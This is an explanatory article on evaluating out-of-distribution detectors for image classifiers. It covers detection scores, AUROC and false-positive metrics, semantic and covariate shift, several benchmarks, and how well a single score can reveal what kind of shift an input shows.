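# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors on several kinds of shift at once

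## Detectors, scores and kinds of shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). An ordinary classifier cannot reject any input, because it always spreads its probability over the classes it was trained on and picks one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car whose sign reader was trained on European traffic signs and then encounters a Chinese one. Without a detector, the reader reports a European sign, and the car may act on it.

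Most evaluations test whether a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A newer kind pools several sorts of unfamiliar input and tests whether the detector's output also reveals which sort an input is. The standard image example uses a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cars, ships and birds. The classifier then receives images of a butterfly, a handwritten digit and a mirror-imaged car. The butterfly and the digit belong to none of the ten classes, while the car still belongs to one because only its orientation has changed. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built their CIFAR-10 experiment partly from these three kinds of image.

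### From an input to a decision

A detector takes an input x and produces evidence about whether x is OOD. For most detectors, this evidence is a single number, the score s(x), and x is flagged if s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. For all the scores below, a higher value is stronger evidence that x is OOD, though some papers use the opposite sign. Lowering τ catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms on in-distribution ones.

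A detector is usually built on a trained network, called the backbone. The network's next-to-last layer gives a feature vector z, and its last layer gives one number per class, the logit fₖ. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The oldest of the common scores is the negative maximum softmax probability, −maxₖ pₖ, from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits that paper with coining the field's name. An input is suspect when the network gives its most likely class a low probability. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, uses all the class probabilities and rises as they become more equal.

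The maximum logit score, −maxₖ fₖ, and the energy score, −log Σₖ exp(fₖ), skip the softmax and so keep the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Suppose one image produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, and another produces 8, 5 and 4. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both images get a top probability of 0.94 and the same entropy. Their energies are about −4.1 and −8.1, and the first image, whose energy is higher, is more suspicious. The overall level matters because unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller feature vectors, as Wang, Vaze and Han found in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024).

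Other methods alter the computation before they take a score:

- ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, and nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. The nudge tends to help familiar inputs more, which widens the gap in maximum softmax probability.
- ReAct caps unusually large activations in the next-to-last layer and then applies another score, often energy.
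- Monte Carlo dropout keeps dropout switched on at test time, so that a random part of the network is missing on each pass. It averages the probabilities over many passes (Jaziri and colleagues use 30), and the entropy of the average can serve as the score.

The Mahalanobis distance works on features. It fits a mean μₖ to the training features of each class and one covariance matrix Σ to all of them, and scores an input by its distance to the nearest class, minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ). Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. It measures how much of z lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features, rescales this into a logit for an imaginary extra class, and uses the softmax probability of that class as the score.

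Diffusion reconstruction error does not require a classifier. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from ID images. The detector adds noise to an input x, uses the model to remove the noise, and measures the distance ‖x − r(x)‖ between the input and its reconstruction r(x). A model trained only on CIFAR-10 photographs should reconstruct a ship better than a digit. DISC, which Jaziri and colleagues propose, keeps many such comparisons as a vector of statistics, while the other detectors here keep one number.

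### Measuring detection

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because, if one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. The usual measure is therefore the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each threshold gives one point on this curve, which combines the share of positives the detector catches (the true positive rate) with the share of negatives it wrongly counts as positive (the false positive rate). The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

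Six scores are enough to compute it by hand. Let three ID images score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and three OOD images 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD image at 0.3 outscores two of the ID images, the one at 0.5 also outscores two, and the one at 0.9 outscores all three. That makes seven wins in nine, an AUROC of 0.78. (A tie would count as half a win.)

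The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, describes one operating point on the curve. It depends on which group is treated as positive, and both conventions are in use. If ID is positive, the detector must accept at least 95% of ID images, which here means all three. The threshold then sits just above 0.6, the OOD images at 0.3 and 0.5 are wrongly accepted, and the FPR95 is two in three. If OOD is positive, the detector must flag all three OOD images, so the threshold drops to 0.3 and one ID image in three is wrongly flagged. The AUROC is 0.78 either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the groups and reversing the sign of the scores does not change any pairwise comparison. An FPR95 is therefore hard to interpret unless the convention is reported with it.

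Both measures depend on the order of scores, so a score can do well on them even when its values are unreasonable if taken literally. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. Real digits usually got even higher values, which gave an AUROC of 0.90. A detector with a high AUROC can also make bad errors on individual inputs. In a demonstration by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a digit classifier with Monte Carlo dropout separated digits from pictures of clothing with an AUROC of 0.97, yet some of the clothing had very low entropy and some malformed digits had high entropy.

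### Semantic shift, covariate shift and where the line runs

Under semantic shift, the input shows a class absent from training, like the butterfly. Under covariate shift, the class is known but its appearance has changed. The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the relation of labels to inputs, P(Y | X), stays the same. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, illustrate both with a model trained on dogs and cats. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is covariate shift, and a fox is semantic shift, even if it resembles a dog. Hodge and colleagues give two more examples of covariate shift, a vision system trained on daytime images and used at night, and a camera whose images start to blur.

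The formal definitions of these shifts vary more than the examples do, and the differences seldom change how anyone would label a given picture. Wang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X) with P(X) held fixed, whereas Tamang and colleagues allow P(X) to change as well. *OODBench* (2026) requires that the training and test labels share no classes. Valdenegro-Toro counts new classes as covariate shift.

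The disagreement over what counts as OOD has larger consequences. Tamang et al. and Jaziri et al. count a corrupted image of a known class as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) treats it as ID, on the grounds that a good classifier should still recognise it. The "full-spectrum" benchmark in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also does this, adding covariate-shifted images to the ID side to make the task harder. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) assigns covariate shift to a separate task, anomaly detection.

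Suppose that the image at 0.9 in the six-score example is a badly blurred car. Under the first convention, it is an OOD image that the detector ranked correctly, and the AUROC is 0.78. If the image is counted as ID instead, the two remaining OOD images are ranked correctly in only four of eight comparisons, and the AUROC falls to 0.5, chance level, although the detector has not changed. AUROCs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers sorted the corrupted images in the same way.

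Both conventions are reasonable, because an alarm about blur is useful when the classifier fails on blurred images and a nuisance when it handles them well. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between being robust to covariate shift and being able to detect it, and they propose a metric, outlier-aware accuracy, that takes account of both. Whether an alarm is useful can depend heavily on the backbone, as the mirror-imaged car shows. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained their CIFAR networks with mirrored copies of the images, a routine practice, so a flipped car is hardly a shift for those networks.

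### Types and families

Semantic and covariate shift are shift types, broad categories of change. Some authors give adversarial perturbation, a small alteration of the pixels designed to mislead the classifier, a type of its own; Jaziri and colleagues file it under covariate shift. An OOD family is narrower. It is one dataset or one transformation that a benchmark gives its own label. For the main CIFAR-10 comparison Jaziri and colleagues use five:

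| OOD family | What the classifier sees | Shift type |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | a known class after a one-step adversarial perturbation | covariate |
| Flip | a known class, mirrored left to right | covariate |
| Occlusion | a known class with about 20% of the image blacked out | covariate |
| Butterflies | photographs of an absent class | semantic |
| MNIST | handwritten digits | semantic, with a very different appearance |

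Identifying the type of shift here means choosing between two options, while identifying the family means choosing among five. A detector's output could separate every altered photograph from every image of a new class without showing whether a photograph had been flipped or attacked. The MNIST row also shows that a family does not always fit cleanly into one type. Its digits are new classes, but they are also white strokes on black, whereas the training set has colour photographs. *COOkeD* calls a dataset "near-OOD" if it differs from the ID data only in its classes, and "far-OOD" if it also differs in appearance, which makes it easier to detect.

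### Why the kind of shift matters

An operator cannot tell from an alarm alone what to do next. Jaziri and colleagues list three responses for a system that keeps learning after deployment: denoise the input, discard it, or retrain on it. A grainy photograph of a car can go through a noise filter and back to the classifier. The system should discard a scanned digit that ended up in a stream of photographs. A butterfly from outside the training classes may be the first of many, in which case someone should label a few hundred and add a class.

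The butterfly and the digit call for different treatment even though both are semantic shift, which is why the paper labels families as well as types. Even a correct family name only partly determines the right response, because that also depends on the system's purpose; a post office, for example, would want the digits. The name can help route an input to the person or procedure that applies the policy, and a bare score is much less useful for that.

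### One input or a whole batch

Some shifts can't be detected from a single input. If pneumonia becomes more common among a hospital's patients, each new chest X-ray may still look like many in the training set. This is called prevalence shift or label shift. In the standard definition, which *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) follows, P(Y) changes while the appearance of each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. Jaziri and colleagues leave it out of their benchmark for a similar reason, namely that it need not alter the inputs themselves. Detecting it requires comparing a batch of recent images with a reference set.

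Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, built a method that diagnoses the shift in a batch of new images without labels for them. It has to separate prevalence shift from covariate shift, such as a new scanner, because the two can change a classifier's outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. Recalibrating the outputs often corrects for prevalence shift, but it can badly damage calibration when the cause is a new scanner.

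The method begins with two tests for any shift at all. One compares the classifier's output probabilities on the batch and on the reference set, class by class. The other compares image features from a self-supervised encoder, a network that learned to represent images without labels. If either test finds a significant difference after correction for multiple testing, diagnosis proceeds as follows:

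1. Estimate from the classifier's outputs how common each class is in the new batch.
2. Resample the reference set to those proportions. If the reference had 10% pneumonia and the batch seems to have 30%, draw a new reference set with 30%.
3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has gone, the diagnosis is prevalence shift.
4. If it remains, covariate shift is present, and the classifier's outputs decide whether it is alone. Where the outputs differed before the resampling and agree after it, the diagnosis is a mixture of both shifts. Otherwise it is covariate shift only.

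Step 3 works because resampling by class reproduces the new batch exactly when P(X | Y) has stayed the same. (The paper's own definition of prevalence shift holds P(Y | X) fixed instead, which does not fit the procedure.)

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, drawing 200 random batches for each setting. It correctly identified prevalence shift in 85% of batches of 500 images and 95% of batches of 1,000. For shifts in scanner or image source, it averaged 89% with 500 images, or 250 examinations for mammograms. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, at 85% with 1,000 images. Both kinds of test were needed, because the output test detected fewer than 5% of changes in the patients' sex ratio on chest X-rays and the feature tests detected fewer than half of the prevalence shifts. The method cannot distinguish covariate shifts caused by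 different patients from those caused by different equipment.

Correctly diagnosing a shift does not establish whether the classifier has become worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) took two chest X-ray classifiers and shifted their internal features only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. A monitor on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor on the logits raised none. When the team degraded the images in 30 ways, the feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the logit monitor in 52%. The size of the feature shift was a poor guide to how much less accurate the predicted probabilities had become.

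## How benchmarks combine several kinds of shift

The classic test of a detector uses one ID set and one OOD set. For example, a network trained on CIFAR-10 scores the CIFAR-10 test images and a set of house-number photographs, and an AUROC summarises how well the scores separate the two. Benchmark papers usually report AUROCs as percentages, with chance at 50. To test a detector more broadly, researchers repeat the test with several OOD sets and average the results. They have to choose which sets to include and how much weight to give each, and these choices can change which detector ranks highest.

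### Near and far groups

Researchers working on OOD detection long chose their own test sets, so their averages were hard to compare. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) standardized the test sets for four ID datasets and ran nearly 40 methods on them. For each ID dataset, they split the OOD sets into a near group and a far group and reported the mean AUROC over the sets in each group.

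For CIFAR-10, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show everyday objects from other classes. The far group has handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Some images in these collections show CIFAR-10 classes, and a detector would score lower for correctly treating them as familiar. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from the scenes. For tuning, they also set aside OOD images that share no classes with the test images.

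This grouping is based on content, which is hard to apply to ImageNet. The usual version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, so it is unclear which new classes are semantically near. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how well detectors did on each OOD set and put the hard sets in the near group. Their finding that near-OOD detection on ImageNet is harder than far-OOD detection is therefore partly circular. When the groups are based on content, near-OOD detection can be easier. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, for example, maximum softmax probability scores 80.3 on the near group and 77.8 on the far group.

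No method performed best on every benchmark. ASH, which prunes and rescales a network's activations, had the best far-OOD result on ImageNet, at 95.7, but on the near-OOD group for CIFAR-10 it scored 75.3, well below the 88.0 of plain maximum softmax probability.

### Corrupted images on the ID side

All the OOD sets described so far contain new classes. OpenOOD v1.5 adds covariate shift in the "full-spectrum" setting mentioned earlier, which adds images only to the ID side. For ImageNet, these are 10,000 images with 15 types of corruption at five severities, a set of the same classes in other visual styles, and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. A detector now has to flag new classes without flagging altered images of known ones, such as a blurred dog. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call the blurred dog unknown, and that flagging it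 may throw away a correct prediction.

Most detectors do much worse here. On ImageNet's near group, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability falls from 76.0 to 60.8, and most other methods also lose more than ten points. MOS, which sorts the classes into a two-level hierarchy, loses the least, falling from 72.9 to 66.2.

The argument for this setting depends on the classifier still recognising the shifted images, and often it can't. The standard network's accuracy drops from 76% on the original ID images to 54% on the enlarged set. The full-spectrum AUROC penalises a detector for flagging a corrupted image of a dog as OOD, even when the network has misclassified that image.

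### Five shift types in BROAD

Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023), in *Expecting The Unexpected*, take the opposite view of corruption and count it as something to detect. Their benchmark, BROAD, has ImageNet as its ID set and twelve OOD datasets in five shift types:

- Novel classes come from three existing collections of photographs.
- Adversarial perturbations come from two attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. The team ran each attack against two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), and tested detectors built on both. Each detector therefore faces attacks on its own backbone and attacks on the other one.
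- Synthetic images come from two generators, BigGAN and Stable Diffusion, which produced 25 pictures for every ImageNet class.
- Corruptions are blur, noise, snow and changed brightness, all at the highest severity.
- Multiple-label images show at least two ImageNet classes, each filling a large part of the picture.

The last type does not fit the division into semantic and covariate shift, because every object in the picture belongs to a known class but no single label is right. Guille-Escuret and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting dangerous objects that is shown a knife next to a hat and outputs "hat". To build the set, they took 17 classes that ImageNet shares with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and chose the 2,000 images in which the second-largest class covered the most area. They also built a single-label control set from the same source.

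The AUROCs below are for the ViT, averaged over the datasets in each type. The Mahalanobis distance appears in two versions, one computed on the last layer's output and one averaged over all layers.

| Detector | Novel classes | Adversarial | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multiple labels | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 95.3 | 59.7 | 66.1 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 75.3 |
| ViM | 95.8 | 56.9 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 68.5 | 72.4 |
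| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 | 74.8 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 63.4 | 77.6 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 | 85.6 | 72.5 | 95.6 | 26.1 | 73.8 |

On novel classes alone, all four score well, and the all-layer Mahalanobis distance is the weakest. It is the strongest of the four on adversarial, synthetic and corrupted images, but scores only 26.1 on multiple labels. A score that far below 50 means that it usually rates images with two known classes as more familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that every existing method did poorly on at least one type of shift, and that for almost every method, no other method did better on every type. A Gaussian mixture fitted to several scores had the best average.

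The score for each type of shift is an average over quite different datasets. Maximum logit scores 76.4 on AutoAttack images aimed at the ResNet but 24.8 on PGD images aimed at the ViT, the backbone the detector uses. This PGD attack cuts the ViT's accuracy to under 1% and produces larger top logits than clean photographs usually do, so the detector tends to rate the attacked images as safer than clean ones. Among synthetic images, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance detects Stable Diffusion pictures well (90.8) but BigGAN pictures hardly at all (54.1).

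BROAD also includes a compromise on whether corruption should count as OOD. In its "error detection" setting, detectors must separate corrupted images that the network misclassifies from ID images that it classifies correctly. Maximum logit then scores 95.6 on corruptions instead of 83.6. Much of its apparent weakness came from corrupted images that the ViT still classified correctly and clean images that it misclassified.

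### Degrees of distance in ICONIC-444

Most OOD benchmarks reuse datasets collected for other purposes, and overlaps between ID and OOD data are common. For example, an OOD photograph of the sky may contain an aeroplane, which is an ID class. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) avoided this in *ICONIC-444* by photographing objects one class at a time as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The dataset has 3.1 million images in 444 classes, mostly foods such as nuts, grains and seeds, along with non-food items such as glass and stones.

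They define four ID tasks, which range from seven almond classes to 324 classes of undamaged food. Each task has four OOD groups. Near-OOD images show food outside the ID classes, and far-OOD images show non-food objects from the same machine. Extreme-OOD images come from public collections such as ImageNet and have nothing to do with sorting. The synthetic group simulates camera failures, data corruption and transmission errors in 25 variants. (In BROAD, "synthetic" means pictures from a generative model, so results under that heading are not comparable.)

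The labels near, far and extreme describe the images, and whether detection gets easier from near to extreme depends on the detector. It does, as one would expect, for GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers with those seen in training. Averaged over the tasks, two backbones and three training runs, GRAM's AUROC is 88.1 on near, 94.0 on far and almost 100 on extreme images. The energy score's AUROC is 77.6 on near, 84.7 on far and only 69.3 on extreme images. For example, energy separates holiday photographs from almonds less reliably than it separates hazelnuts from almonds.

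Krumpl and colleagues also argue for a stricter operating point. Throwing away 5% of good almonds is too much waste for a food-processing company, so they report the FPR99, the share of OOD images that pass when the detector must accept 99% of ID images. GRAM was the best of 22 methods by this measure too, but it let through 55% of near-OOD and 37% of far-OOD images, compared with 36% and 20% at 95% acceptance. Some of the far-OOD objects it accepted were ones that people would find easy to reject. On the almond task with one of the backbones, GRAM accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts at the 95% setting.

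### Grouping datasets by measured distance

Both ways of forming groups so far have a weakness. Judging by content takes human judgement, and judging by difficulty uses the detectors' own results. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, measure distance with a separate model instead. They use CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions to place both in one vector space. The procedure has three steps:

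1. Convert the ID set and each OOD set into CLIP vectors.
2. Compute four distances between each OOD set and the ID set. Two compare the clouds of vectors as a whole. The third uses the angle between an OOD image and the nearest ID class average, and the fourth uses the similarity between the image and the names of the ID classes.
3. Group the OOD sets by these distances with k-means, an algorithm that divides points among k centres so that each point belongs to the closest one. Here k is 3, giving near, mid and far groups.

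The grouping depends on the ID set, as it should. SVHN, a set of house-number images, is in the mid group when the ID set is CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and in the far group when it is Tiny ImageNet. The results were fairly stable. The order of the datasets was similar across three versions of CLIP for three of the four distances, but it varied for the distance based on class names. A second clustering algorithm gave the same groups in all 12 configurations, and dropping any one distance changed the order little. The number of groups was less stable, since the same selection rule gave three for the smaller ID sets and two for ImageNet.

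The middle group matters because different detectors do well in it. With a ViT and CIFAR-100 as the ID set, OpenOOD's two-way split leaves eight methods tied for best on the far group. With three groups, a reconstruction-error method leads on the mid group, while ViM and a related method lead on the far group. (Rank tests determined which methods counted as tied.)

The distances depend on CLIP, which Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier warn may be less reliable for closely related classes, such as variants of an aircraft, and for small industrial defects. CLIP may also place two datasets far apart when the classifier under test confuses them. Near, mid and far groups also can't replace shift types, because a distance measures how far a dataset lies from the ID data, not in what way it differs. A set of noisy cars and a set of clean butterflies could end up in the same group.

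### What a pooled AUROC averages

BROAD's mean gives each shift type the same weight, while a pooled benchmark puts all the OOD images together and computes one AUROC. AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one OOD image, that the detector ranks correctly. If every shift type is compared with the same in-distribution images, the pooled AUROC is therefore the average of the per-type AUROCs, weighted by the number of images of each type.

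Suppose a test has m ID images and n OOD images, of which nₖ belong to type k. Let Aₖ be the AUROC for type k alone, written as a fraction. Type k takes part in nₖ × m comparisons with ID images and wins Aₖ × nₖ × m of them. The pooled AUROC is the number of wins over all types divided by the total number of comparisons, n × m. The m cancels, which leaves

A_pool = Σₖ wₖ Aₖ, where wₖ = nₖ / n.

The pooled AUROC is the mean of the per-type AUROCs, weighted by each type's share of the OOD images. This is exact as long as the detector and the ID sample are the same for every type.

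Two of the detectors in BROAD show how much the weights matter:

| Make-up of the OOD pool | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of each type | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| 60% novel classes, 10% of each other type | 85.3 | 81.5 |
| 60% adversarial, 10% of each other type | 67.5 | 79.7 |

Maximum logit leads by about four points when the mix is mostly novel classes and trails by twelve when it is mostly adversarial images, although both detectors are the same in each row. The calculation is only illustrative, because one of the five AUROCs uses a different ID sample. Guille-Escuret and colleagues compare the multiple-label images only with ID images from the 17 chosen classes.

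An equally weighted average can give the same weight to each type of shift or to each test set. BROAD tests each backbone on 14 sets, because both attacks come in two versions. If each set has equal weight, the all-layer Mahalanobis distance averages 83.1 and maximum logit 75.9. This reverses their order under equal weighting of types, because there are four sets of adversarial images and four of corruptions, but only one with multiple labels.

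Dataset size can also affect the weighting unintentionally, because pooling images gives larger datasets more weight. OpenOOD's near group for ImageNet has one set of 49,000 images and another of 5,879. Zhang and colleagues average the two AUROCs, so each set counts for half, but pooling the images would give the larger set 89% of the weight. In ICONIC-444, near-OOD images would make up 58% of a pooled test for almonds and 18% for the 324-class food task. Krumpl and colleagues avoid this imbalance by giving the four groups equal weight in their average.

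The same counting on the ID side helps to interpret the full-spectrum results. If half of the enlarged ID set were shifted images, an AUROC of 60.8 overall and 76.0 for the original images would imply about 45.6 for the shifted ones. Maximum softmax probability would then be lower for a corrupted or restyled picture of a known class than for a picture of a new class slightly more than half the time.

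The rule also holds for the false positive rate if ID is the positive class, as in ICONIC-444, because the ID images alone fix the threshold. Each type then has its own false positive rate at that threshold, and the pooled rate is their weighted mean. OpenOOD treats OOD as positive, so the threshold is set to detect 95% of the pooled OOD images. Adding a hard type moves that threshold and changes the number of ID images flagged as OOD, so the pooled rate is no longer a weighted mean of the separate ones.

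### Four different tasks

A collection of OOD families can support at least four tasks, and a good result on one need not carry over to the others:

1. Detect each shift type separately. The test compares one type at a time with ID images and gives one AUROC per type.
2. Detect OOD inputs in a pool. One AUROC covers the whole mixture.
3. Name the family when every input is known to be OOD. With five families there are five possible answers, and random guessing on a balanced test is right 20% of the time.
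4. Name the family when inputs may also be ID. With five families there are six possible answers.

BROAD, OpenOOD and ICONIC-444 measure how well a detector separates out-of-distribution inputs from in-distribution ones. Telling apart the five CIFAR-10 families introduced earlier instead means naming the family each input belongs to. This task has no in-distribution inputs, because none of the five families contains unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs.

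The per-type AUROCs and the weights determine the pooled AUROC, but neither kind of AUROC determines how well an OOD image's family can be identified. A detector that gives every ID image a score of 0 and every OOD image a score of 1 has a perfect AUROC on every type, but its scores can't be used to tell a butterfly from a digit. Conversely, a statistic could separate mirrored cars from digits perfectly but fail to detect the mirrored cars because it gives them the same values as ordinary cars.

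Leaving out the ID class makes naming look easier than it will be in use. Take a stream of 1,000 inputs, of which 10% are OOD. The detector flags 5% of ID inputs and catches 80% of OOD inputs:

| | Inputs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 900 | 45 | 855 |
| OOD | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

The 125 flagged inputs go to a classifier that labels each one with a family. If its only labels are OOD families, it mislabels all 45 ID inputs. Even if it labels all 80 flagged OOD inputs correctly, its accuracy is only 64% (80 of 125). If it labels 90% of them correctly, its accuracy falls to 58% (72 of 125). The 20 OOD inputs that the detector missed get no label.

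The problem gets worse when OOD inputs are rarer. If they make up 1% of the stream and the other rates stay the same, the detector flags about 50 ID inputs and 8 OOD ones, so even a flawless family classifier is right for only about 14% of flagged inputs. If the name decides how the system responds, the system applies an unnecessary treatment to each misnamed ID photograph.

Adding an ID class lets the second stage correct false alarms, but a classifier can then score high plain accuracy on the full stream by always answering "ID", as in detection. Accuracy reported separately for each family and for ID inputs is more informative.

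### Detecting and naming in stages

A system can also combine detection and naming by putting each input through a series of checks. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) does this for MonuMAI, an app that classifies monuments in users' photographs as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque. Users have also sent in blurred pictures, photographs of ordinary buildings and of monuments in other styles, and images unrelated to architecture.

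The cascade has four gates, each of which makes a yes-or-no decision:

1. Is the input an ordinary colour photograph? An OOD detector rejects things like handwritten digits and textures.
2. Does it show a building? A classifier trained on 50,000 images of each kind decides.
3. Is the building a monument? A second classifier handles this.
4. Is the monument in one of the four known styles? The team fine-tuned the app's own classifier to spread its probability evenly over the four styles when a monument belongs to none of them. The gate rejects images with high entropy.

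The gate that rejects an image also determines its type. For example, an image that fails at the third gate is a building but not a monument. Images that fail at the fourth are candidates for new classes, and an expert can review them. An image that passes all four is ID, so the cascade performs the naming task with ID as an extra class.

Antequera-Sánchez and colleagues tested the cascade on 6,354 images, of which 1,038 showed monuments in known styles. Each gate correctly classified 92% to 94% of the images in its own test. Of the images the whole cascade accepted, 88% were monuments in a known style, compared with 41% for the app's original filter. The cascade accepted little more than 100 OOD images, while the original filter accepted about 1,300. But the cascade also accepted only 76% of the monuments in known styles, compared with 90% for the original filter.

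Each gate rejects some images it should pass, and these losses accumulate. The first two gates each passed about 98% of the images they were meant to let through, while the third passed 94% of known-style monuments and the fourth 81%. If the gates' errors were independent, about 73% of these monuments would pass all four, which is close to the measured 76%. Each of the roughly 250 rejected monuments was labeled with an OOD type, as were the 45 false alarms in the stream of 1,000.

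The original filter was a weak baseline. It rejected an image only when the app found no architectural elements, and the app tends to find them in repetitive patterns. The comparison does not show that four gates are better than a single strong detector, especially because the team trained the gates on examples of the kinds of images they were meant to reject.

The results also measure detection more fully than they measure how well the cascade identifies the type of shift. The end-to-end figures count only whether the cascade accepts an image, and each gate's own accuracy comes from a separate two-way test. Some textures pass the first gate, and the second gate may then reject them as non-buildings. That counts as a successful detection even though the cascade has the type wrong, having grouped a texture with ordinary photographs of people and cars. A table comparing each image's true type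 with the gate that rejected it would show how often this happens.

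## What a single score can and cannot say about shift type

Many scores, like the CLIP distances between datasets, ignore the direction of a shift, so two OOD families can both score far from the ID data but have the same scores as each other. For example, a detector might have two independent features, each with a variance of 1, where ID inputs cluster around (0, 0), noisy cars around (3, 0) and butterflies around (0, 3). The distance from the ID centre has the same distribution for cars and butterflies, so no threshold on it can separate them. Checking which feature is larger tells cars from butterflies correctly 98% of the time.

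*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) proves a general version of this for the Mahalanobis distance. If the ID and OOD data are Gaussian with the same covariance, and the detector fits one Gaussian to the ID data, the AUROC depends only on the length of the shift relative to the ID spread, not on its direction.

Real scores overlap in a similar way. Jaziri and colleagues plotted the scores of their CIFAR-10 families for several detectors, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance. Each family's scores shifted away from those of the ID images but overlapped heavily with the other families' scores. The order of the families was much the same for every detector, with the FGSM and flipped images closest to ID and the butterflies and digits further out. Jaziri and colleagues describe it as impossible to tell types apart from one score, but this is too strong, because a consistent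 order means that the score carries some information about the family.

### The best accuracy a score allows

The overlap between families sets an exact limit on how often anyone can name the family from the score. Suppose there are k equally common families, and let fᵢ(s) be the density of scores in family i. A naming rule has to give one answer at each value of s. Inputs from family i with scores in a small interval ds make up fᵢ(s) ds / k of all inputs, and this is the share that the rule gets right by answering "i" there. The best rule therefore names the family with the highest density at s. Adding up over all scores gives

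best type accuracy = (1/k) ∫ maxᵢ fᵢ(s) ds.

The limit applies to any method that uses only the score, including thresholds, clustering and neural networks. It equals 1/k if all the families have the same score distribution and 1 if their scores never overlap. If some families are more common than others, the formula weights each density by its family's share instead of 1/k.

For example, suppose ID scores follow N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Scores for families A and B follow N(2, 1), and scores for family C follow N(5, 1). If a family's scores have mean μ, the difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score is normal with mean μ and variance 2. The family's AUROC is therefore Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The AUROC is 0.92 for A and B and almost 1 for C, so the mean across the three families is 0.95.

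A and B share a density, which crosses that of C at 3.5, halfway between their means. Above 3.5 the best answer is C. Below it A and B are tied, so no rule can do better than always answering A. Answering C above 3.5 and A below it gets 93% of A right, none of B and 93% of C, an average of 0.62, compared with 0.33 by chance. Alternating between A and B below 3.5 would divide the errors differently but leave the average the same.

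Other arrangements of three families with unit variance give very different results:

| Mean scores of A, B and C (ID = 0) | Mean AUROC | Best type accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 1.5, 5.5, 9.5 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| −4, 0, 4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

In the middle row, the families are well spaced, and one score is enough to tell them apart almost perfectly at the same mean AUROC as before. In the bottom row, the mean AUROC is at chance because A scores below the ID inputs as reliably as C scores above them, yet the family can still be identified from the score. Some real families do score below ID inputs. In BROAD, for example, images with several known classes usually had a lower all-layer Mahalanobis distance than ordinary images, meaning they were scored as more familiar.

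A second statistic can raise the limit. Suppose A and B, which have identical scores in the top row, follow N(0, 1) and N(3, 1) on a second measurement independent of the score. A simple rule labels an input C if its score is above 3.5. Otherwise, it labels the input A if the second measurement is below 1.5 and B if it is not. This rule's accuracy is 0.89, regardless of C's values on the second measurement.

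With real detectors the densities have to be estimated, and a histogram with very narrow bins overestimates the limit. If every image has its own bin, the estimate is 100%. It is safer to choose the rule on one set of images and measure its accuracy on another.

### Distributions that share a score

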